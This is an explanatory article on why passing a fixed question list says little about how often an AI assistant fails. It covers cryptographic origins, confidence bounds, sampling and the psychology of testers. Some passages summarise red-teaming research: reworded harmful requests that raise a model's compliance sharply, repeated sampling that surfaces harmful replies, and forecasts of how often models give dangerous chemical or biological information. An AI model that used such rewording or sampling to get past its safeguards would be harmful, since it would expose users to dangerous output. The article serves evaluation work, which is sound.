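# Limits of Known-Answer Testing for AI Assistants

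## What is a known-answer test, and what is it good for?

A known-answer test checks a system by giving it an input and comparing its reply with a correct answer fixed beforehand. Engineers have tested encryption hardware this way since the 1970s. Organisations that build AI assistants, programs that use a large language model to answer questions in ordinary language, now do much the same with lists of questions and expected answers. They often release an assistant to the public because it scored well on such a list. How far a good score justifies release depends on which questions are on the list and how well the assistant's replies to them predict its replies to other questions.

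In an invented example, a city council builds an assistant that answers questions using passages it finds in the council's documents. Before launch, staff ask it 50 questions from the council's FAQ page and check each reply against the answer on the page. One question is "How do I renew a resident's parking permit?" The page's answer is that residents apply online, with proof of address, in the four weeks before the old permit expires. The assistant gets all 50 right, and the head of digital services approves the launch.

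That approval makes the exercise an acceptance test, a check after which someone decides whether a system may be released. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, from ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, describes such testing as formal and based on acceptance criteria. The council's criterion was agreement with its FAQ page.

### Origins in cryptography

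In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that uses a 56-bit key to turn a 64-bit block of readable data into a 64-bit block of ciphertext. Manufacturers built their own DES devices and needed a certificate from the Bureau to sell them to federal agencies. *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Gait, 1977) describes how a device was certified. A small computer fed it 291 prepared inputs, compared each output with a stored result and printed an error message at any mismatch. The run took three to five minutes.

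The 291 tests rely on the structure of DES rather than on sampling the 2^56 × 2^64 = 2^120 (roughly 10^36) possible combinations of key and data. Much of DES consists of permutations, which only move or copy bits. They are linear: L(x ⊕ y) = L(x) ⊕ L(y), where ⊕ adds two blocks bit by bit without carrying. Any 64-bit block is a sum of blocks that each contain a single 1, so a permutation that handles those 64 blocks correctly handles every block correctly. The non-linear part of the cipher is eight lookup tables of 64 entries each. There is no such shortcut for the tables, so every entry has to be tested. The Bureau searched at random, in nearly 200 trials, until it had a set of 19 inputs that together use every entry at least once.

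This reasoning assumes that the manufacturer honestly tried to build DES. A dishonest one could have made a device that only stored the 291 published results. Although DES has a complete specification, the Bureau did not rely on the prepared questions alone, because "the test set is known to all", as Gait put it. It added a second test, which ran four million rounds of two encryptions and one decryption on pseudo-random data and compared the outputs with those of the Bureau's own DES machine. This second test could take eight hours.

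NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-1*, a 1994 standard for cryptographic equipment, defines a "known-answer" test as running an algorithm on data whose correct output the tester already has. The standard required equipment to run this test each time it powered up, and to stop all cryptographic work if the test failed. NIST still publishes such inputs and outputs for current ciphers. Its *CAVP Testing* page says they can be used for informal checks but that using them does not replace formal validation.

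### From ciphers to assistants

The same three parts appear throughout software testing and in what AI developers call an eval. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an eval as giving an AI an input and then applying grading logic to its output. The third part needs a test oracle, the means of judging whether a reply is right, which can be a stored answer, a rule, an expert or another model. The oracle was a file of stored results for the 291 DES inputs and a second machine for the random ones. For the council, it is the FAQ page and the member of staff who reads the replies. ISTQB allows an oracle to be a manual, another program or a specialist's knowledge, but not the code under test, because a program that supplies its own expected answers can hardly fail.

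The standard for the DES cipher specifies exactly one correct output for every possible input. The council's assistant has no such specification, because nobody could write down the right reply to every sentence that a resident might type into it.

The assistant accepts any wording, and no small set of questions can serve the purpose of the single-bit blocks, because correct answers to a few questions don't guarantee correct answers to the rest. An assistant that answers correctly about renewing a permit and about moving house can still be wrong about renewing a permit after moving house.

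The comparison can also go wrong. "Do it on the website, up to four weeks before it runs out, and have a recent bill ready" is a good reply, but an exact match would reject it because it shares few words with the FAQ answer. A looser rule that looks for the word "online" would accept a reply telling residents that they cannot apply online. Professional testers have similar problems. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the marking rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive program, it scored 95%, so most of the apparent failures had come from the test and its set-up.

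Another difficulty is that an assistant's replies vary between runs. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, which developers adjust through a setting called temperature, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. The council asked each question once, so it saw only one of the many replies the assistant might give. Asking each question several times would help with this difficulty, but not with the other two.

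The comparison is still possible, but a person or a model has to judge the reply, usually against a list of points that a good reply must contain, instead of a program matching characters. Some questions have no answer that anyone could store beforehand, so they need a different kind of marking.

### Four kinds of question

Residents will also ask questions that aren't on the FAQ page. The mix of questions, wordings and contexts in an assistant's real use is called its usage distribution. Software testers use a similar concept, the operational profile, which ISTQB defines as the tasks a system performs together with their probabilities. A test set is informative about real use to the extent that it resembles this mix, or at least covers the parts where failures are likely or serious.

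All 50 of the council's questions are anticipated questions, meaning that the builders foresaw them and may have designed the assistant to handle them. "How do I renew a resident's parking permit?" is an extreme case because the assistant searches the FAQ page that contains it, so the search only has to find a passage that repeats the question word for word.

A user-phrased question is worded as someone who needs the answer and does not know it would ask it, such as "permit runs out friday but ive moved, same zone, do i start again". The person asking does not know whether the council would call this a renewal, a change of address or a new application, so they cannot use the heading the answer is under.

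An out-of-distribution question is unlike those the assistant was trained, tuned or tested on. Suppose a resident pastes in the full text of a 1974 canal mooring agreement and asks whether the mooring counts as an address for a permit. The council's staff tried nothing like this. They can't easily tell whether the underlying language model's training data included anything similar, so in practice people usually label a question out-of-distribution based on what the builders know they covered.

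An adversarial question is one that someone writes or selects because it is likely to cause a failure. For example, a tester might ask, "Now that the council has scrapped permit fees, how do I claim my refund?" when the council has not scrapped them. The assistant may accept the false premise and explain how to apply for a refund that does not exist.

These kinds overlap. A resident who had heard a false rumour might sincerely ask about the refund, and the same question would then be user-phrased. How a test's questions were chosen matters most, because that determines which failures the test could find.

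### What the tests do well

The council's 50 questions are still worth having. They take an afternoon to collect and little effort to run again, and they would expose a major fault quickly. If a software update emptied the search index, or a badly worded instruction made the assistant refuse every question about money, running the list would reveal the problem before any resident noticed. Failing the test is strong evidence that the assistant is unreliable, because one that cannot answer the council's own FAQ is unlikely to do better elsewhere. A pass is much weaker evidence of reliability, since an assistant could answer all 50 questions correctly and still fail often enough for residents to notice. For teams at the start of development, Anthropic recommends no more than 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough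 for a small set to reveal.

The questions are probably most useful after launch, for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether it broke something that used to work. Assistants need this often because they have many parts that can change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of high-value cases, including past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a major part of the document collection changes. The tests check for specific kinds of damage, such as new factual errors or weakened refusals, and allow the wording of replies to differ from before.

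The expected answers in a known-answer test need a source independent of the assistant. It is quicker to save whatever the assistant says today and treat any later departure as a fault, but this builds the assistant's current mistakes into the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes the same habit in conventional software, where older test-writing tools record a program's current behaviour and so treat it as correct. It also cites a finding that tests that language models generate from faulty code inherit the faults, with the share of faults detected falling from 25% to about 14%. If the council's assistant quotes last year's permit fee on the day someone saves its replies, a later version that quotes the right fee will fail. Someone also has to update the expected answers when the fee changes.

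Known-answer tests also allow a fair comparison between versions, since every version faces the same questions. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) is an unusually complete public example. The organisation provides legal education to the public in British Columbia, and its chatbot, Beagle+, has the same basic design as the council's assistant. Staff assembled 42 questions from real people, mostly hard ones:

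- 8 high-risk questions that the organisation's websites answer very well
- 8 that the websites do not answer at all
- 9 that the websites leave unanswered although they cover the topic
- 5 that depend on up-to-date knowledge of the law
- 12 from recent conversations with an earlier chatbot, to round out the mix of topics

For each question, the staff wrote an ideal response and listed the key points it should include. Three lawyers then rated every reply for safety and for value to the person asking. Safety mainly meant legal accuracy on points that affect someone's rights or next steps. The lawyers rated replies from seven configurations between September and November 2023.

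| Configuration | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompt 1 | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, prompt 1 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompt 2 | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, prompt 2 | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, prompt 2, lower temperature | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4, prompt 3 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompt 3 | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

Some of these rows differ in only one respect, which makes them easy to interpret. With prompt 2 and the same search settings, switching from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 raised the number of safe replies from 35 to 41. Prompt 3, which asked for links to sources and plainer language, raised the number of very valuable replies from 1 to 10 on the same model, and switching to GPT-4-turbo raised it further to 25. Lowering the temperature appears to have reduced the number of safe replies by two, but rerunning the same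 configuration might well change the number by as much.

The last row also contains one very unsafe reply, which an average would hide. In its guidance for departments that run chatbots, the University of Notre Dame says any harmful reply should block a launch, whatever the overall score. It also tells departments to set the pass mark before they test, because a mark chosen afterwards tends to be set to fit the result. It suggests testing with 50 to 100 questions in users' actual words, "including the vague and badly spelled ones", with several phrasings of the common questions and at least 15–20% edge cases, such as ambiguous, hostile or out-of-scope messages. The council's list reaches the recommended size and has written correct answers, but it has no misspellings, alternative phrasings or edge cases.

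## What does a clean pass say about how often an assistant fails?

The council's assistant answered all 50 questions correctly. Suppose it gives wrong answers to a share p of everything residents ask and, for now, that the 50 questions were a random sample of what they ask. The chance of 50 correct answers is then (1 − p)^50. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass cleanly about 61% of the time, one with a 5% failure rate about 8% of the time, and one with a 10% failure rate about 0.5% of the time.

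To turn this into a statement about p, one can ask which failure rate would give a clean pass of n questions only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 5.8% for n = 50. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean pass less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper confidence bound. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 5.8%, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

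When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 6% for 50 questions. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many passes. To say "below 1 in 1,000" with the same confidence, the council would need 2,995 correct replies with no wrong ones. If residents ask 2,000 questions a week, a failure rate of 5.8% means 116 wrong answers a week, compared with two at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

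The calculation assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the usage distribution and that the replies are marked correctly. If the person marking them overlooks one wrong answer in five, 50 apparent passes cannot rule out failure rates up to 7.3%. The calculation also assumes that nobody has tuned the assistant to the list. If the assistant first got 47 right and the team then fixed the other three, the later score of 50 does not come from a fresh sample. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) argue in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that once programmers have corrected the faults that certain tests exposed, there is no reason to give those tests any further weight.

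### Questions from the wrong place

The council broke the sampling assumption by taking its questions from its own FAQ page. Suppose the council anticipated 70% of residents' questions, and the assistant fails on 1% of those and 20% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067, or 6.7%, although a clean pass was supposed to make a rate above 5.8% unlikely. The assistant would still pass fifty anticipated questions with probability 0.99^50 = 0.61, compared with 0.933^50 = 0.03 for fifty questions from real use.

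We can compare this faulty assistant with a sound one that fails on 1% of questions of every kind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the assistant is sound, divided by the probability of the same result if the assistant is faulty. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

| Test, with no failures seen | Chance if sound | Chance if faulty | Likelihood ratio |
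|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anticipated questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 500 anticipated questions | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 50 questions from real use | 0.61 | 0.03 | 19 |
| 14 unanticipated questions | 0.87 | 0.04 | 20 |

The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the head of digital services began with even odds that the assistant was sound, the FAQ test leaves them even, but a clean pass on 50 questions from real use raises them to about 19 to 1. Under the decision rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), those odds justify release if releasing a faulty assistant is no more than 19 times as bad as needlessly delaying a sound one.

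Adding more anticipated questions to the test doesn't help. With 5,000 of them, the council could measure the 1% failure rate on anticipated questions quite precisely, but the rate on the other 30% of questions could still be anything from zero to 100%. The overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%.

Kaur states that a clean pass on questions from one distribution puts no upper limit on failures under another, unless something links the two, because the failures could all occur on questions that the test almost never includes. To see how far apart the distributions are in practice, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Sets like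 these may well resemble the requests of people who mean harm, as their designers intended.

The FAQ test lacks what the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls severity. In her account, a test of a claim is severe if it would very probably have revealed a flaw in the claim had there been one, and passing supports the claim only to the extent that the test was severe. If the claim that the assistant fails on less than 6.7% of residents' questions were false in the way described above, 50 questions from real use would have produced at least one failure with probability 0.97, and the FAQ questions with probability 0.39. Even this 0.39 comes from failures on anticipated questions, which the sound assistant would show just as often. The 95% bound of 5.8% fits the same account, because at that failure rate 50 randomly drawn questions would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

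### Finding out what people will ask

Testers need to know something about how a system is used before they can sample that use at random. In the early 1990s John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a procedure for writing an operational profile. The developers list the customers, the kinds of people who use the system, the modes it runs in and the operations in each mode. They assign a probability to each and then choose tests in those proportions. For the council, even a crude profile that divided traffic into anticipated and unanticipated questions would have shown that the FAQ test left out the unanticipated 30%.

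The probabilities can be hard to get. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) collect the reasons in *Proportional sampling strategy*: new software has no usage record, usage changes over time, and different users have different habits. They quote the testing author Boris Beizer, who says that sampling without such knowledge "isn't even random testing, it's arbitrary testing". But a team that already has an assistant in service can sample from recorded conversations, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

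Another objection is that a profile gives little weight to rare situations, however serious. Perhaps one question in 10,000 comes from someone who will be homeless tonight, and a sample of 50 questions will almost certainly include none of these. An assistant that always got them wrong could still have a very low overall failure rate.

### Random samples against chosen questions

Software engineers have argued since the late 1970s about whether to draw test inputs at random or choose them by category. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into categories, such as questions about parking, bins and council tax, and tries at least one from each. One textbook of the period called random testing "probably the poorest" method of designing tests, while another recommended it for a program's final testing.

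In 1984 Duran and Ntafos used simulation to compare partition testing with random testing. They generated programs whose inputs fell into 25 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. One test from each class was barely better at finding a failure than 25 tests drawn at random. Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation, varying the number of classes, their failure rates and the number of tests in each. Partition testing was still only slightly better. In the original case, 32 random tests were as good as one test from each of the 25 classes, so random testing could easily be the better choice if defining the classes took any effort.

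The gap between partition and random testing widened when Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone classes rarer in use. With no link between rarity and failure, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.68 and random testing with 0.58. With a strong link, the figures were 0.71 and 0.48. They concluded that choosing inputs helps only when it puts more tests where failures are likely, and that merely covering every category does little. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), however, defends the usefulness of partition testing and says that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are incorrect.

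The council example has the strong link, because the assistant fails most on the less common kind of question. Fourteen unanticipated questions are therefore worth as much as 50 from real use, as the table shows. But this depends on the tester correctly suspecting where the assistant fails most. A tester who wrongly believed it failed most on anticipated questions would choose 50 of those and do far worse than someone drawing questions at random.

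Cautious testers who don't know where the failures are can give each class tests in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues report a proof that partition testing done this way is never less likely than random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures lie. No other way of dividing the tests has this guarantee for every program. If size is measured by share of use, the council would ask 35 anticipated questions and 15 unanticipated ones. That gives a 97.5% chance of exposing at least one failure in the faulty assistant, compared with 96.9% for 50 random questions. The gain is small, and the greater benefit is probably that the council would have to look for 15 questions that its FAQ page doesn't answer.

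Deliberately chosen questions are good for finding failures, but the share an assistant fails is not its failure rate in real use unless testers know how much of that use each class of question makes up. Hamlet and Taylor think testers routinely confuse finding failures with measuring reliability, hunting for failures until they find no more and then calling the program reliable. They calculate that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about one time in 25. A tester would need about 4.6 million successful tests on inputs that mirror real use to have 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

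### Paraphrases and repeated runs

A council that wants more than 50 questions would learn little by rewording the ones it has, because the results would not be independent. If the assistant finds the right passage for "How do I renew a resident's parking permit?", then it will probably also pass when the question is "How can I renew my parking permit?"

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the council's 50 questions were ten topics in five wordings each, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect would be 3, the effective sample size would be about 17, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 5.8% to roughly 16%. Kaur, who applies the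 correction to safety tests, treats it as an approximation, but a proper model of the correlation also raises the bound.

Rewordings of the same question can still produce very different results, so they are worth including as long as nobody counts them as new questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 dangerous requests and estimated how often several open models would comply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that Phi-4 complied was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

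Running the same prompt several times measures something different from running many prompts once. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests and compared each model's most likely reply with 10,000 randomly sampled replies to the same request.

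| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models, and an automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. With 3.13 million replies per model, even a few false alarms per million would add some requests to the last column. But false alarms at that rate can't explain the whole jump.

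If a tester can collect only 50 replies, asking 50 different questions gives a better estimate of the failure rate across real use than asking ten questions five times each. Repeating the ten questions can show which of them are unreliable, but it covers only ten situations. A report should also make clear whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 held-out prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were bad. The share of bad responses, which is what users would experience, is unknown.

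### Rare failures at scale

Small failure rates matter when many people use a system. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares 99.9% accuracy with 99.999%, which over a million queries is the difference between 1,000 failures and 10. A test of 50 questions cannot distinguish these rates, and a test of a few thousand barely can. The paper also finds that language models' failures follow systematic patterns instead of spreading evenly over the inputs, so uniform sampling mostly tests inputs where nothing goes wrong.

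A clean pass is weaker evidence about how often a model fails when failures are rarer. Kaur shows this with likelihood ratios for the 520 prompts of AdvBench, comparing each failure rate with one twice as high. A clean pass favours 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, which is substantial, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A model that produced harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 with probability 0.59. Kaur concludes that such tests can support claims about common failures, and that their publishers should say which claims those are.

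Engineers of safety-critical software reached this limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, supporting the requirement through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

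Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs improve the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it had not. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate such reliability in complex software, even by combining tests with other kinds of evidence.

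### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that teams unable to run enough tests to see rare failures might still estimate how often they happen from near misses. A single reply shows only whether a failure happened, but each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Among 1,000 queries that all produced acceptable replies, some will have come closer to failure than others because their elicitation probabilities were higher.

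The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many replies or by reading from the model the probability of one particular bad reply.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ.
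4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel, ln S is approximately linear in the score.

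Suppose one query in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.0005% and 0.06%, so a tester who sampled one reply per query would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries, so it predicts a score of −1.0 for the worst query in 100,000. That score corresponds to an elicitation probability of 6.6%, so a user who sent that query a few dozen times would probably get the bad reply.

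Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in many wordings. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

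A smaller experiment came closer to real conditions. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

An error of one or two orders of magnitude is large, but it may be tolerable when there is no other estimate. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. It therefore corrects for the size of the test but not for a bad choice of questions. The council could not have used its FAQ questions to forecast failures on questions it had not anticipated.

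Later tests have had mixed results. Estimating small probabilities by sampling takes a very large number of replies, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then reweighted the replies to recover the original model's probabilities. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals. They applied it to 7,725 reworded requests and used a random 30% to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions agreed well with the results. The test was probably easy, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

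Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got a worse result on natural data. They used real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

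Schwarzer and Niekum identify several sources of error in the forecast. Chance variation in the top few scores usually pushes it too high. It comes out too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than the straight line assumes, or if later use contains a rare kind of input that the test happens to lack, even when both sets come from the same distribution. They built an example of the latter in which specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecaster could predict the model's response to the attacks from the scores of ordinary prompts, so they fine-tuned the model itself to bring its worst scores closer to the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in the constructed example. On the toxic prompts, a version of the fine-tuning that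 changes the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

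## Why do test writers choose questions the assistant can answer?

The council's staff took all 50 questions from a page that the assistant searches. They may not have been careless, since psychologists and software engineers have seen people do much the same while trying to test something properly. Two habits help to explain it. People tend to choose cases where they expect a system to work, and people who have just read an answer word the question differently from people who need it. The habits can occur separately. A tester might pick a difficult topic but describe it in the FAQ page's words, or pick an easy topic and describe it as a resident would.

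### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known experiment on how people choose cases comes from the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. A student wrote down three more numbers with a reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether they fitted. Students could do this as often as they liked before announcing a rule, and those who announced a wrong one carried on. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". One first-year student's attempts went like this:

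| Numbers tried | Did they fit? | Rule the student then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | All yes | Add two each time |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Both yes | The middle number is the average of the others |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Both yes | The two gaps are equal |
| 12 8 4 | No | Add the same number each time |
| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of size |

The first nine sets were all evenly spaced, and eight of them fitted Wason's rule, which required only that the numbers rise. Those eight also agreed with the student's ideas, so more sets like them could never have exposed the mistake. The tenth set was unevenly spaced and still fitted, which ruled out every earlier idea.

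Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the students whose first announcement was wrong. For each set that agreed with the reasons they had written down, they tried an average of 1.79 that conflicted with them, compared with 0.24 for the other students. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases.

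### When positive tests are sensible

Psychologists usually call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think the term is too broad. Someone who tests "increases by two" with 6, 8, 10 may just be looking where they expect the rule to hold, rather than protecting a favourite idea. Klayman and Ha call this a positive test strategy, and they show that whether it misleads people depends on how the rule they are testing relates to the real one. In Wason's task the students' rules were usually too narrow, so positive tests kept succeeding. If the real rule had been "consecutive even numbers", then "increases by two" would have been too broad. Only a positive test could then have exposed the error, such as 1, 3, 5, which increases by two but breaks the real rule.

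The council's belief that the assistant answers residents' questions well is also too broad, because the assistant answers only some kinds well. Positive tests, in which staff ask questions they expect the assistant to answer correctly, are the right kind for the council to run, since a wrong reply counts against the belief. The council's mistake was to take all its test questions from the FAQ page, where the belief is true.

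Klayman and Ha also work out when positive tests are the more likely way to expose a wrong rule. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and h the share that the rule picks out. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case the rule picks out lacks the property, and z⁻ the chance that a case it leaves out has the property. Then

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻(1 − h)/h

If the rule picks out about the right number of cases, h is close to t and this becomes z⁺ ≈ z⁻(1 − t)/t. If one person in 100 has a disease, z⁺ is 99 times z⁻, so examining people who fit the rule reveals its errors far faster than examining everyone else. The strategy therefore works well when the property is rare and the rule is about the right size.

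A chatbot's builder usually meets only the condition about size. For the faulty assistant in the previous section, 93.3% of replies in real use were good and the builder believed all of them were, so the two sizes were close, but good replies were not rare. Klayman and Ha suggest that when a property is common, people tend to study its rare opposite instead. If 80% of people had some disease, for example, researchers would look for what made the other 20% immune. For the council, this would mean guessing where the assistant gives wrong answers and testing it there. Even a guess as crude as "questions that aren't on the FAQ page" would help, as the 14 unanticipated questions in the previous section did.

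There is some evidence that people find a rule more easily when they also look for a rule behind the cases that don't fit it. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the 2-4-6 task in which the experimenters called each set either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted the rule. The participants ran even fewer tests of sets that they expected not to be DAX. However, they treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests of that too, and many more of them solved the problem. A council could try the same thing by asking its staff to describe the questions that the assistant gets wrong, and then to test that description.

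Positive tests can also fail, regardless of their direction, because the question draws similar answers whether or not the hypothesis is true. In one series of experiments that Klayman and Ha discuss, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often asked what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer this similarly because the question invites everyone to describe extroverted behaviour. The FAQ questions have the same defect, which is why their likelihood ratio was 1 in the previous section.

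### Programmers testing programs

Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, reported two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software against a specification, a document that describes what a program should do. The participants mostly tried only the functions that the specification described. Greater expertise reduced this tendency, as did a fuller specification in one of the two experiments, but neither removed it.

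Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification, and whether the program contained errors. The shortest specification only sketched the program's features, a longer one explained how the program handled valid input, and the longest also covered invalid input. A test counted as positive if it used valid input and negative if it used invalid input. For a field that asks for the number of a month, 7 would be a positive test and 13 a negative one. Positive tests dominated under every condition, although less strongly among more expert testers and with fuller specifications. In a second study, participants talked aloud while they worked, and their remarks suggested that they took their ideas for tests from the specification.

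*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) reports that testers across several such studies ran about four positive tests for every test that challenged the program. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one, and still mostly tested whether the program did what it should. The "advanced" testers in the two 1994 papers were senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science, so those results may not fully apply to professional testers.

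A ratio of four to one matches the operational profile if four-fifths of real input is valid. It is a problem only if the neglected tests would have found more faults. Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark investigated this in *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*. They had 14 master's students each write a program to score a game of bowling, along with tests for it. Half the students used test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code that has to pass it. All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run every student's tests on every other student's program.

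The students wrote 146 positive tests, which checked behaviour that the requirements stated, and 71 negative tests, which checked behaviour that the requirements left open. The positive tests detected 226 errors, about 1.5 per test, and the negative tests detected 348, about 4.9 per test. The researchers also scored each test's quality, giving more credit for failing a good program than for failing a poor one. In the test-driven group, negative tests made up 29% of the tests and earned 65% of the score.

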